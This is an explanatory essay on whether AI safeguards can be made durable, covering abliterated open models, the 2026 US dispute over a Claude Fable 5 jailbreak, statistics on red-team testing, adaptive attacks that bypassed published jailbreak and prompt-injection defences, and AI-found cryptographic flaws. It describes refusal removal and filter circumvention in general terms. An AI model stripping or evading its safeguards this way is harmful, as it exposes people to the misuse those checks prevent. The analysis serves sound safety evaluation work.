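Most people who want an open model without refusals can download one that someone else has already modified. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Many are labeled "abliterated", meaning that their refusals were edited out without retraining. At the end of May, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* counted over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

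Much of the growth comes from automation. The head of an AI security company told NPR that removing a model's safeguards used to require a senior specialist, but that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it. A free program can remove them in a few minutes. The labels don't show how well each alteration worked or how many people use the altered model. The models' developers can't find out either, because the models run on private computers.

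The Chinese company Z.ai released the model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. On 31 August, Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, launched a product based on it and advertised the product for hacking work that "other models refuse to do". Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that the product lacks many of the model's original safeguards. GLM-5.3's refusals therefore held for 30 days at most. Abliteration also claims that the model's other abilities "carry over unchanged". It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the *TamperBench* results suggest that people can often remove refusals without losing much else.

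An Abliteration spokesperson told Wright that the company's models won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. But SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* says the company had no robust check on customers' identity.

In September, according to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known flaws in web browsers in 12 per cent of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after Anthropic removed its restrictions. Anthropic sells competing models and has an interest in open ones being seen as dangerous, but *TamperBench* reports similar findings for smaller models.

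Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed for breaking into systems or writing malicious code. In early October, the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Other models with similar descriptions stayed up, including some from the same person. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. The rule is hard to apply because a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for crime.

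Defenders of these models say they have legitimate uses. Security testers need to imitate attackers, and customers of mainstream services complain that harmless questions are refused. The developer of the free program told NPR that a few large companies should not decide what is acceptable. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and giving everyone a model with the safeguards already removed. The evidence of harm so far is mostly anecdotal. For example, NPR mentions a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives.

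Tamper-resistant refusals would have to survive both fine-tuning and this kind of editing to have much effect on the market. Data filtering could limit what an altered model knows about biology. It would probably limit the hacking skills that Abliteration advertises much less, because a model that programs well enough to be worth downloading already has many of them.

### Who had promised durability

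Most claims that safeguards would survive tampering have come from research teams and concern fairly small models that the teams had modified themselves. TAR's developers made the boldest claim and later narrowed it. O'Brien and colleagues specified how many steps and how much text their claim covered, and PATCHER's developers specified their attack and its length, so others can check both claims.

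The developers of the most capable open models have published much less. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most of these models don't mention tampering tests. They knew of only one model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying harmful fine-tuning before release. OpenAI's worst-case tests of that model measured what an attacker could achieve, which is different from promising that the safeguards would hold. Several leading developers had said by August 2025 that they filtered harmful material out of their training data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked that the filtering worked.

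Neither Wright nor Stokel-Walker says that Z.ai claimed GLM-5.3's refusals would survive alteration. If Z.ai made no such claim, the altered copies don't show that it misled anyone. Given those copies, though, buyers and regulators should treat refusals in an ordinary open-weight model as a default setting that any user can change, unless the developer has published evidence to the contrary.

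## The US government's demand for unbreakable guardrails, June 2026

Developers in the earlier cases chose how much to promise, but in June 2026, according to press accounts, US officials insisted that Anthropic build safeguards for its model Claude Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. Anthropic had said on the day it released the model that preventing every serious jailbreak was probably impossible.

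### What Anthropic said at the release

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release. The companies used it to find and repair flaws in their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to the Glasswing companies.

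In its launch post, Anthropic described Fable as a model "that we've made safe for general use". When Fable's filters flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

The phrase "safe for general use" sets no limit on who the attacker is or how hard they try, but the rest of the post qualified the claim. Outside testers had found no universal jailbreak, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short first test. An unnamed partner tried 30 published jailbreak techniques, and Fable did not comply with any harmful single-turn request about cyberattacks. Anthropic wrote that it was "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks". It hoped to make the remaining ones so slow and expensive that it could catch them before anyone used them widely.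 To help catch them, it began keeping customers' traffic for 30 days.

Press coverage left out some of these limits. Semafor reported that hackers had tried to bypass the safeguards and that "none were successful". Anthropic had said this only of universal jailbreaks, and its post implied that an automated attacker had succeeded on some simple tasks.

### From release to withdrawal

Within days of the launch, a researcher known as Pliny posted what he said was a bypass. Anthropic disputed the claim and, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its strongest safeguards to get truly dangerous material. A user who gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse has not necessarily bypassed the separate filter. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim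 Against Claude Fable 5* observed that such claims and denials had become as predictable as the product launches.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were also testing Fable. They found a way to get information from it that they thought could help in a cyberattack, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) uses interviews with more than half a dozen people involved to reconstruct what followed. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

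On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. In a letter that arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get government approval before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The rule covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by ten o'clock it had switched both models off for everyone, three days after Fable went on sale.

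Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government set a 90-minute deadline, having never before suggested that exporting Fable was a security threat. According to Fortune (2026), senior White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and used export controls as a last resort. Both accounts could be true, since the government could have set a short formal deadline after hours of requests.

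### The officials' reasons

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* noted that the government did not publish the directive, and Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The officials' reasons are therefore known mostly from press reports, which don't all agree.

According to CyberScoop, the administration concluded that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable, foreign adversaries could too. Of the administration's reasons, this one bears most directly on the safeguards. Politico reported, according to IAPP's summary, that officials were "unmoved" by the arguments of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, because they believed Amazon's findings were proof enough. Anthropic had itself told the public that models of this class were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, so officials who took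 that warning seriously had some reason to be alarmed when a bypass was found within two days.

A senior official also complained to Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless in how it responded to the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government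 asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

The jailbreak doesn't explain why the directive restricted Mythos 5, but this worry probably does. Users received Mythos 5 with the hacking safeguards already lifted, so a weakness in Fable's filters was no reason to restrict it.

Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary of commerce, later told Congress that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns before the letter went out. Kessler's account is compatible with Herrera and Nolan's sequence of events if the call prompted the evaluation, but the evaluation would then have taken about a day.

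### The demand

Amodei spent the weekend trying to get the decision reversed, and by Sunday senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on guardrails for Fable "that can't be bypassed". They add that many AI security experts think every current model can be jailbroken in some way and know of no technical fix.

This was a demand for an absolute claim. Anthropic could not honestly have made one, and no test could have confirmed it.

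It is less clear how literally officials meant the demand. Herrera and Nolan paraphrase it and do not name the officials. Friday's ultimatum had been narrower, requiring Anthropic to fix one jailbreak. That weekend David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote on X that the issue was serious but "should be easily resolved". He is unlikely to have said that about something he knew specialists thought impossible. Perhaps officials wanted different things, or some did not realize how much they were demanding.

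### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic replied on the evening of the withdrawal. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which here means those that open up a wide range of hacking abilities, from narrow ones, which get some information in particular circumstances. The company said that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and somebody would probably find universal ones eventually. Its strategy was to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to watch for the ones that got through.

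By that standard, Fable's safeguards had not failed. Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and that the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a possible narrow one. Anthropic had nevertheless read a report that it believed was the basis of the directive. The flaws Fable identified were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass.

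Anthropic then warned that recalling models over findings like this "would essentially halt all new model deployments" by every leading developer. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but independent evidence supports the warning. The UK AI Security Institute had found jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025, so a rule against any jailbreak would have applied to all of them.

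Officials could answer that such a rule only needed to cover models with exceptional hacking skills. Anthropic had already accepted something close to this when it withheld the first Mythos model from the public. It also said in the statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. So the two sides agreed that a serious enough jailbreak would justify keeping a model off the market, but disagreed about whether this one was anywhere near that serious.

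### What the evidence showed

Anthropic gave the report to Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security and a pioneer of programs that pay people to report security flaws. She said Anthropic was not paying her. According to Techzine, she described herself as the only outside expert to have read the report.

Moussouris wrote in an article quoted by Willison (2026) that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused one request but accepted another for closely related work, and the researchers then did several more steps by hand. Moussouris told The Atlantic, in a passage Willison also quotes, that this was "the model working as intended" for defence. A programming assistant has to be able to repair security flaws, which requires recognising them.

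Accounts of her view differ slightly, mostly over the word "jailbreak". Techzine reports her saying that no jailbreak took place, while Kahn (2026) writes that she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk from attackers. The researchers did circumvent the filter, whether or not the help they got was dangerous, because the filter had refused the same help when the request was described differently.

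On that question the evidence favours Anthropic. Over the following two weeks the company compared Fable with other models, and it published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The statement of 12 June had not mentioned this code, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. A foreign adversary could therefore already have got the same help from a Chinese model.

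These were Anthropic's own tests, but other specialists reached similar conclusions. CyberScoop quoted experts who said nobody had shown a way past Fable's safeguards to the new abilities that worried officials. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware. More than a hundred security experts urged the government to withdraw the measure.

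However, the Amazon report could not show that those abilities were out of reach. Showing that would have required using the same method on a task that only a Mythos-class model could do. The officials' inference was sound but limited, since an adversary could presumably repeat what Amazon had done, but the officials could not tell from this what the adversary would gain.

### How the dispute ended

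The talks in Washington had ended by Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore the models and write a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak posed a serious danger. Within a week of the withdrawal, they were negotiating a standard that allowed for some jailbreaks.

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. S&P Global calls this a partial reversal, whereas Anthropic says simply that the controls were lifted. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could get access to Mythos.

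The main technical change was a new filter trained on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said that the filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that the model might still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The 99 per cent figure covers only that technique, which attackers can vary. The filter also interrupted harmless programming work more often, though Anthropic did not say how much more.

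Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so this was a second-party test. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair summary, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards it had acted against.

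The government therefore accepted much less than guardrails that nobody could bypass. In the post announcing Fable's return, Anthropic repeated that it was "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that officials could not sustain the restriction while similar abilities were available elsewhere. In return, officials also got Anthropic's promise to give designated agencies early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

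### Deciding how serious a jailbreak is

In its post of 30 June, Anthropic divided jailbreaks into finer categories than in its first statement. It calls a jailbreak minor if it gets through only the safety margin, meaning the probably harmless requests that the filters block as a precaution. A jailbreak is narrow but harmful if it unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. On 12 June Anthropic had called Amazon's finding a potential narrow jailbreak, but it now classed every reported jailbreak of Fable as minor.

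The distinction is sensible because a filter with a wide margin will have many small, harmless failures. But Anthropic decides where the margin ends, so outsiders can't easily check whether a given failure is minor.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic began drafting a common scale that would make such judgements less dependent on the developer. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

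| Criterion | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of turning it into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It needs specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

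Such a scale might not have settled the argument in June, as Amazon's finding shows. On Anthropic's evidence, the finding scores low for capability gain and breadth. But it would score high for discoverability, because the technique was simple and made headlines within days, although the researchers had to do some work by hand after using it. The post does not explain how to combine the four scores, so an official who cared most about how easily an adversary could find and use a jailbreak might still have rated this one as serious.

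Fortune (2026) described the plan as a common scoring system with a shared playbook for responding. At the end of June it was a non-binding proposal, and Anthropic expected it to change. The company also wanted the rules written into regulation that applied equally to all leading developers. That would have been a major policy change for the administration, which only weeks earlier had issued an executive order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), though critics said the export controls amounted to licensing anyway. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was "on very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

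When the controls on Fable ended, DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Anthropic kept releasing models of this class to the public. Its system card for Fable 5.1 again did not claim that nobody could jailbreak the model, and Fable 5.2 was generally available by November.

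## What testing can show about a safeguard

If Anthropic had assured US officials in June 2026 that nobody could bypass Fable's guardrails, no number of failed attempts could have proved the claim, and one working bypass would have refuted it. Failed attempts can support narrower claims, and how strongly they do so depends on who made the attempts, what the testers knew and how hard they tried. Lately it also depends on whether the testers were people or automated systems.

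### Herley's argument

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, applied this asymmetry to computer security in general in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). He treats a secure system as one that will avoid bad outcomes indefinitely. No observation can show that a system will never be broken, though a break itself can be observed. Herley had used a password of six lower-case characters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident. This doesn't show that the password was secure, nor does it refute people who say that somebody will guess such a password, because they can always reply that it hasn't happened yet.

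To say that a safeguard "cannot be removed" is to claim that it is sufficient to protect whoever has it. Herley does not object to claims of that kind, because a successful attack can refute them. He is more worried by claims that a measure is necessary, for example that a chatbot without an output filter is unsafe. Refuting that claim would require showing that a chatbot without the filter is secure, and nobody can observe that a chatbot is secure. New attacks can therefore add to the list of measures developers must take, but no evidence can justify removing one.

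A prediction that somebody will eventually break a safeguard has no date, so no run of good results can count against it. Anthropic and its critics both make this prediction about jailbreaks, and it is probably right. Richard Doherty's forecast that BD+ would last ten years was wrong, but it was better made in this respect because it could be shown right or wrong.

Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference, and what result would show that it doesn't. A condition such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because people can always dispute whether a particular attacker met it.

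He also explains why we often learn little from comparing outcomes. Passengers on ships with lifeboats fare no better than passengers on ships without them until a ship sinks. Attackers may ignore a weak point while they have an easier way in. And if an attack hits one user in a million each year, measuring the effect of a countermeasure would probably take millions of users and several years. This last problem is severe for filters on questions about weapons, because the disasters they are meant to prevent are far too rare to count. Developers instead count the forbidden answers that testers obtain, and have to assume that fewer answers would mean fewer disasters.

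Herley's argument is about strict proof and refutation, and most evidence falls somewhere in between. If experts would probably have broken a weak safeguard within a week, then surviving a week of expert attack is a reason to think that a safeguard isn't weak, even though it may be broken later. Herley accepts something close to this, writing that probabilities are very useful in practice once one assumes attackers with realistic knowledge and costs. His argument also applies only to claims about an unlimited future. If a maker promises that a safeguard will hold for six weeks, customers can check after six weeks. And it isn't obvious how much it matters that a claim fails a test Herley took from the philosopher Karl Popper, since Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, found little clarity about what "scientific" means in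 security research.

### What 3,000 clean hours are worth

A standard formula turns a run of failed attacks into a number. Suppose that attackers find breaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that what happens in one hour doesn't affect the next. The chance of finding no break in T hours is then

e^(−λT)

The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5 per cent of the time is the one for which e^(−λT) = 0.05. That gives λT = ln 20, which is very nearly 3, so

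λ ≈ 3/T

In Anthropic's private test of its first filters, people attacked for at least 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Under the statistical rule of three, when a test of n hours finds no break, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n per hour. Here that is 3/3,000, or one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. If the true rate were any higher, a test of this length would find none less than one time in twenty. This is different from a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below the bound.

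At one break per 1,000 hours, the upper bound from the private test, the 3,700 hours of the later public contest would produce 3.7 breaks on average. Anthropic counted one universal jailbreak, which fits that bound. But zero or seven breaks would have fitted too (at the upper-bound rate, seven or fewer would occur about 96 per cent of the time), so the private test was of little use for predicting the result. Using Anthropic's best estimate of 4,720 hours for the private test lowers the bound to about one break per 1,570 hours, and the expected number in the public contest to at most 2.4.

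The amount of testing needed rises quickly as the claim gets stronger. To show by this method that a filter is broken less than once per 100,000 hours of attack, a developer would need 300,000 hours in which no one breaks it, or about 150 people attacking full time for a year.

All of this assumes that hours of testing are interchangeable, which they were not, even within one contest. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days of the public contest, and four people passed in the last two. If successes had been equally likely at any time in the week, the chance of all four coming in the last two days would have been less than 1 per cent. Entrants had presumably learned from their failures, and they may have learned from each other. Once somebody publishes a working method, the next person may need only minutes. Sharing can also make the total hours overstate how much was tested,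 because a hundred people who all try the same well-known tricks mostly repeat one person's work.

The testers' skill matters at least as much. Suppose, for illustration, that only a tenth of the 3,000 hours came from people with a real chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The test then amounts to 300 skilled hours, and the bound becomes one break per 100 skilled hours. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell what the right fraction is. The UK AI Security Institute's expert took just over seven hours to break a leading system, so a few such people could matter more than all the other entrants combined.

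The two contests also used different questions, and a method that works on eight questions may fail on a ninth. The private test used a stricter prototype of the filter. Rewards affect who enters and how long they keep trying, and someone who could make more by keeping a jailbreak secret would have had no financial reason to enter either contest.

The bound therefore applies only to people like the private test's entrants, attacking the same prototype with the same questions for the same reward. It still shows how weak a claim 3,000 clean hours would support, even if every hour had counted in full.

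### Tests in which the attacker adapts

A developer can run a fixed list of attacks and report how many succeed. This takes little work and makes products easy to compare, but the developer may have built the safeguard with the same list in mind. In an adaptive attack, the tester knows how the defence works and designs the attack to defeat it.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 paper by Nicholas Carlini and co-authors, explains how to test in this way for people who defend image classifiers against pictures altered to fool them. One check is whether the attack has converged, meaning that more effort no longer changes the result. A tester who has run an attack for 100 steps should run it for 200. If it succeeds more often, the first test stopped too early, and its result mainly reflected how long the attack ran. If nothing changes, that attack has probably done all it can, though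 a different one might still work.

Another check is to remove the limits on the attacker. An attacker who can change a picture without limit should always be able to fool the classifier. If an attack fails even then, the attack is faulty, and its earlier failures are not evidence that the defence works. For a hosted AI model, the equivalent would be to try the jailbreaks with the filter switched off. Researchers who re-tested RepNoise and TAR took the same general approach when they repeated the original attacks and varied their settings.

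The guidance calls its checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and says that some useless defences would probably pass every item. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still cites the checklist as its reason for using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks with automatic convergence checks. AutoAttack covers two items on the list well, variety and convergence. But it uses the same settings for every defence, so it can't replace a tester who has studied the specific defence.

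*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which examined thirteen published defences, shows how such a tester works. The researchers read each paper for reasons why the defence might still be vulnerable, tested those ideas, and then built an attack specifically for that defence. They got past all thirteen, although the original developers had attempted adaptive tests of their own. The researchers wrote that some of the techniques might well help, but that a developer needs a strong adaptive evaluation to say so convincingly.

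Defences for language models did no better five years later. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). They bypassed all twelve, most of them in more than 90 per cent of attempts. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

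An attack success rate near zero on a developer's own fixed test is therefore very weak evidence. The two papers do not show that every defence would fail this way, because the researchers chose which defences to attack and tested published techniques, with no company banning accounts or fixing holes during the attack. A safeguard that survives an adaptive test by capable outsiders has passed a much harder test than a list of known attacks. It could still fail against an attack those outsiders did not think of.

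### What can be proved

Cryptographers prove limited claims about security under stated assumptions. For example, *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (2012) considers the claim that an attacker who can perform at most 2¹⁰⁰ basic operations and collect at most 2⁵⁰ blocks of messages has no more than a 2⁻²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of breaking a certain method of detecting altered messages.

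A claim like this depends on a theorem and an assumption. The theorem shows that anyone who could break the method could also break AES, the standard cipher inside it. The assumption is that nobody can break AES with that much effort, and the evidence for it is that many capable people have tried and failed. RSA, a system for encryption and digital signatures, similarly relies on the unproven assumption that factoring is hard. As AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains, multiplying two prime numbers is easy, but working out which two were multiplied is very hard.

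Even specialists can misstate such claims. The 2012 paper argues that AES, RSA and other systems are far less secure under cryptography's usual definitions than people had supposed, because those definitions count any attack program that exists mathematically and leave out the work of finding it.

Herley points out that a proof can't contain more than its assumptions do. He adds that the first successful attack will expose a cryptographer's wrong assumption that attackers cannot do something, but nothing will ever expose a wrong assumption that they can. As with Nvidia's handshake, a proof covers only what it describes. In November 2026, *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on a proof for the messaging app Signal that engineers had produced with the help of an AI system. A proof about an encryption protocol doesn't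 stop anyone from reading messages on an unlocked phone.

Most safeguards in products like disc players and chatbots lack two things that make security proofs possible in cryptography. The first is an exact definition of a break. A forged signature either passes the check or doesn't, but people disagree about which chatbot answers are harmful. The second is a secret key that the attacker lacks. A disc player's owner, who may be the attacker, has the whole device, including any keys stored in it.

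A maker could get round the second problem by scrambling a program so thoroughly that customers could run it but learn nothing from its code. Cryptographers call this obfuscation. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a 2001 paper by Boaz Barak and colleagues, defines it strictly, requiring that people who have the scrambled program learn no more from it than they could by giving it inputs and reading its outputs. The paper proves that no method can do this for every program. It constructs programs containing a secret that anyone with the code can recover, however scrambled the code is, but that no one can recover from inputs and outputs alone. The proof relies on the fact that someone who has a program's code can feed it into another program, which someone who sees only the outputs can't do.

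The theorem rules out a universal scrambler that meets that standard, but cryptographers can still hide the secrets of some simple programs, such as one that checks a password. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to meet a weaker standard for all programs, under assumptions that cryptographers considered well founded, though the method was far too slow for practical use. So the theorem doesn't prove that every game protection or every safeguard in an open-weight model must fail. Even perfect scrambling would not have stopped people from copying DVDs, since the player has to show the film and the customer can record it.

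Researchers have also proved limits for content filters. David Glukhov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can correctly judge every possible text by its meaning, for much the same reason that no program can predict what every other program will do. This rules out a filter that blocks all harmful text and no harmless text. It doesn't rule out a filter that blocks all harmful text but also some harmless text, and every real filter blocks some harmless text.

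*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and others, proves that some language models can interpret harmful prompts that no filter with less computing power than the model can distinguish from harmless ones. This means that no outside filter with less computing power can work for every model. The result doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model, or to one that reads the model's internal calculations, as part of Anthropic's newer system does. The proof also holds only if certain cryptographic assumptions are true.

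These theorems can show that an absolute claim about a whole class of safeguards is false, but they don't estimate how many hours or dollars it would take to defeat a particular one. A developer who wants to know how long a particular filter will last still needs people to attack it.

### When the attacker is an AI system

Almost all the records of how long a safeguard held come from attacks by people. AI systems now find flaws too, including some that people had missed, and in 2026 they found several in cryptography.

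HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers, and it was a candidate for adoption by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a way to weaken HAWK significantly and had also found a new attack on a shortened version of AES. Neither result affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green warned in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the two results were very different in quality.

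Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that the model found the weakness in HAWK in about 60 hours, after the scheme had survived two years of expert review. For the smallest test version, the attack reduced the work of recovering a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of some 67 million. Birch gives a cost of around $100,000 in computing time, presumably for finding the weakness, since the attack itself would take only a few hours on one server. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme.

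Two years and 60 hours are not directly comparable, because nobody recorded how many hours the experts had spent on HAWK. It may matter more that the person running the experiment had no particularly relevant expertise in cryptography and contributed only project management, according to *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*. Human hours were unequal partly because people differed in skill, and in this experiment the model supplied the skill.

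Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that, in Google DeepMind's work on RSA with 1024-bit keys, two AI agents repeated a laboratory forgery that another group had carried out in September. NIST no longer allows this old key size for new signatures. The agents finished in under four days, compared with five months for the first group's experiment. They wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 experiments and fixed their own errors. The computation fell from the equivalent of 1,380 years on one processor core to 391.

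Most of that improvement came from better programming and organisation, not a new way to break RSA. The comparison also somewhat overstates what the agents achieved, because they had up to 300,000 processor cores and attacked a software imitation of the signing device, while the earlier group attacked a real one. The forgery needs about four billion requests to the signing device, which many owners would notice. A second DeepMind paper described a way to make each further 1024-bit key about 30 times cheaper to factor, but nobody has built it yet. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, notes that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

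The agents' work still matters for how long safeguards hold, because engineering often delayed attackers for months after they knew what to do. Records for factoring RSA numbers have also started to fall faster. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number, 16 days after the previous record.

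On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses had always been there. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat and did not affect NIST's new standards for resisting quantum computers, but they now plan to replace their own older cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. American and British authorities had a joint goal of the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026).

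The statement repeats the traditional view that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". That view is still reasonable, but these systems had earned trust by withstanding human attackers, and a new kind of attacker found in months flaws that people had missed. The length of time a system has held is evidence about its security against the attackers who existed during that time. Defenders can also benefit, because they can now search for such flaws before they release a product. HAWK failed while it was still a candidate, when a scheme's failure does the least harm.

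It is less clear how far the lesson applies to other safeguards. AI systems seem to do best when they can try many ideas with little effort and check each one automatically, as they can with a forged signature. Attacks on chatbots nearly meet these conditions, because another model can grade the answers. The Xbox One is a harder target, because an AI system could write the attacker's tools but somebody would still have to wire up a console. Denuvo's years of success are probably the weakest guide to the future, because they depended on a shortage of skilled crackers.

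A low rate of breaks per hour also offers less protection against AI attackers, because many can work in parallel. At the upper bound of one break per 1,000 hours, a thousand agents as capable as the private test's entrants would on average find one in about an hour. A company that hosts its model could notice so many attempts and block the accounts, but if someone ran the same search on a downloaded model on their own machines, the developer would not see it.

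## Standards proposed for claims about AI safeguards

No test can show that a safeguard will never fail, but developers still have to describe their safeguards to customers and governments. Researchers, government bodies and lawmakers have proposed rules for what developers should claim and what evidence they should give.

### Ratings by time and tools

After re-testing TAR, Qi and colleagues advised developers to limit their claims as makers of burglar-resistant safes do. UL, an American product-testing company, awards a TL-15 rating if a safe's door resists 15 minutes of attack with common hand tools, lock picks, portable electric tools, carbide drills and devices that apply pressure. A TL-30 safe must last 30 minutes against the same tools plus power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. A safe fails if testers open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through it. UL counts only the time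 when a tool is working on the safe, so a real burglary would take longer.

A buyer can tell from the rating which tools the attacker had, for how long, what counted as success, and what UL did not test. An ordinary TL-15 test covers only the door and front face, while a safe whose other sides have also passed is labelled TL-15x6. The abstract making the August 2024 claim for TAR did not indicate the claim's limits in this way, because it did not mention the kind of fine-tuning that had already defeated the defence.

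Common Criteria, an international standard that governments use when they buy security products, has a more general method. An evaluator gives points to each attack that works, according to what it demands of the attacker:

| What the attack demands | Fewest points | Most points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | More than six months: 19 |
| Skill | None in particular: 0 | Several kinds of expert: 8 |
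| Knowledge of the product | Public information: 0 | Its most closely guarded secrets: 11 |
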